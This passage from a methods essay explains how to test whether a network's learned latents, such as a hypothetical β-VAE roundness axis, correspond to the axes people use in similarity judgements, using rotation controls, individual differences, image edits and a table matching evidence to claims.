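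The experiment also needs controls. Other edits that change the picture as much, such as moving the object sideways, should affect similarity judgements only as much as the model predicts. Changing the roundness latent should not change people's ratings of size and colour. The latent fails the test if changing it affects similarity judgements no more than an edit that should make no difference.

Researchers can also look for changes that alter a latent's value but not people's judgments. Cronbach and Meehl note that coaching may raise pupils' scores on a mental test without improving their schoolwork, which counts against the test as a measure of intellectual ability. Similarly, if tiny changes to an image's pixels greatly raise its value on a roundness latent without making the object look rounder, the latent responds to something other than what people perceive as roundness.

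Even a successful edit can be ambiguous, because an object made rounder may also look softer, and people might be responding to the softness. A further set of pictures could include hard balls and soft boxes, for which roundness and softness predict different choices.

Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte also used stimuli on which rival models disagree in a 2020 study of handwritten digits. They generated images that different networks would classify as different digits, and asked people how likely each digit was. A model based on variational autoencoders and trained with digit labels predicted the answers best. A model that predicts people's answers worse than its rival on such images loses support, even if both do equally well on ordinary ones. However, the best model has only been shown to be better than the others in the test, and its lead may be smaller on ordinary images,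 as in the gloss study.

### Do different people share the axes?

INDSCAL uses differences between people to identify the axes they share. Carroll and his colleagues applied it to judgements of colour. One axis ran roughly from red to green, and people with red–green colour blindness gave it less weight than others. This is unusually good evidence for an axis, because it connects the judgements to an independent fact about the people who made them.

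The same test could use a network's latents as the axes. Researchers would fit weights for each person and use them to predict that person's later judgements. The latents fail the test if rotated axes predict individual differences equally well, or if people's weights change unpredictably between sessions. A person's weights should also predict their performance on other tasks. For instance, people who give roundness a lot of weight might notice small differences in it sooner.

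### An illustration: testing a roundness latent

Suppose researchers train a β-VAE with ten latents on drawings of simple objects that vary independently in roundness, elongation, size and lightness. Only four latents respond to the images. Raising one of them turns a box into a ball, so the researchers call it roundness. Another seems to track elongation.

But people might compare these objects along other axes, such as resemblance to a ball (round and short) and to a sausage (round and long). Rotating the roundness and elongation axes by 45 degrees gives these two axes.

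The researchers hold the network fixed, discard the six unused latents and rescale the other four to have the same spread. If they kept the unused latents and rescaled them too, rotations would mix noise into every axis, and the original axes would do better than the rotated ones simply because of that noise.

To check the name given to a learned dimension, researchers can have people rate new objects for several properties. A correlation of 0.81 with ratings of roundness and 0.35 with ratings of softness supports calling the dimension "roundness", but it doesn't show that people use roundness to judge similarity. If both correlations were 0.8, the researchers would need to test objects that are round or soft but not both.

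**Similarity and the rotation control.** People see a reference object r and choose which of two others, a or b, is more like it. The model measures the difference between objects i and j as

d(i, j) = Σₘ wₘ |zᵢₘ − zⱼₘ|

where zᵢₘ is the value of object i on latent m and each weight wₘ is zero or more. The probability of choosing a is 1 / (1 + exp[d(r, a) − d(r, b)]). The researchers fit the four weights to some people's choices and test the model on new people and objects. They then rotate the axes and fit the weights again, using the same training choices.

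| Axes | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The network's four latents | 71% |
| Random rotations (middle 95% of 1,000) | 63–68% |
| Only roundness and elongation turned, by 45 degrees | 66% |
| Best rotation for the training choices | 72% |
| Noise ceiling | 76% |

These results favour the network's axes. If the random rotations had also scored about 71%, the researchers could say only that the latents contain information people use. If rotating the roundness and elongation axes into ball and sausage axes had raised the score to 74%, the new axes would describe people's choices better, however natural the name "roundness" seemed.

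The researchers next pick pairs of objects that people find equally similar to a ball-shaped reference. They edit the image of one object in each pair so that its roundness value is 0.7 units closer to the reference's. The fitted weight for roundness is 1.2, so the model predicts that people will choose the edited object 1 / (1 + exp[−1.2 × 0.7]) = 70% of the time. New participants choose it 68% of the time. When the researchers instead move the object sideways, which changes as many pixels, participants choose it 51% of the time. This is evidence that roundness affects their judgements. If the roundness edit had also left the figure near 50%, roundness would seem to play little part in these comparisons, even if everyone could see the change.

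When people sort objects by roundness, independent variation in elongation slows them by 8 milliseconds. When they sort by resemblance to a ball, variation in resemblance to a sausage slows them by 70 milliseconds. People can therefore attend to one of the network's axes and ignore the other much more easily than they can with the rotated axes, ball and sausage resemblance. If both delays were about 60 milliseconds, the researchers should drop the claim that people have a separate roundness axis, but could still say that roundness affects similarity.

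**Repetition.** Finally, the researchers train nine more networks from different random seeds, and a similar roundness latent appears in seven of the ten. They can conclude that people use roundness to compare these objects and that the latent in the network they tested measures it well, but not that every β-VAE learns such a latent or that people would use roundness to compare photographs of furniture.

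### Matching the evidence to the claim

The four claims that a "match" can stand for, from the same similarities to axes in use, need different evidence.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The network's similarities correlate with people's without fitting | Same similarities | Whether the same properties produce them |
| Fitted features predict new people's judgements of new images | Same information | Which axes people use, and whether the network relies on a cue that merely accompanies the human property |
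| The predictions carry over to categorising and discrimination | Same information, in more than one task | Which axes people use |
| The learned axes predict similarity judgements better than random rotations | Same axes | Whether other axes would do better still |
| People can attend to one learned axis and ignore another more easily than they can with turned axes | Same axes | Whether people use these axes when they judge similarity |
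| Individual differences fit the learned axes better than turned ones | Same axes, and some evidence that people use them | Whether the weights also hold in other tasks |
| Changing one latent changes similarity judgements as predicted, and control edits do not | Axes in use, if the axes have also passed a rotation or attention test | Whether people respond to another property that changed at the same time |
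| People side with one model on images where rivals disagree | Whichever claim the rivals disagree about | Rivals that nobody has tested |
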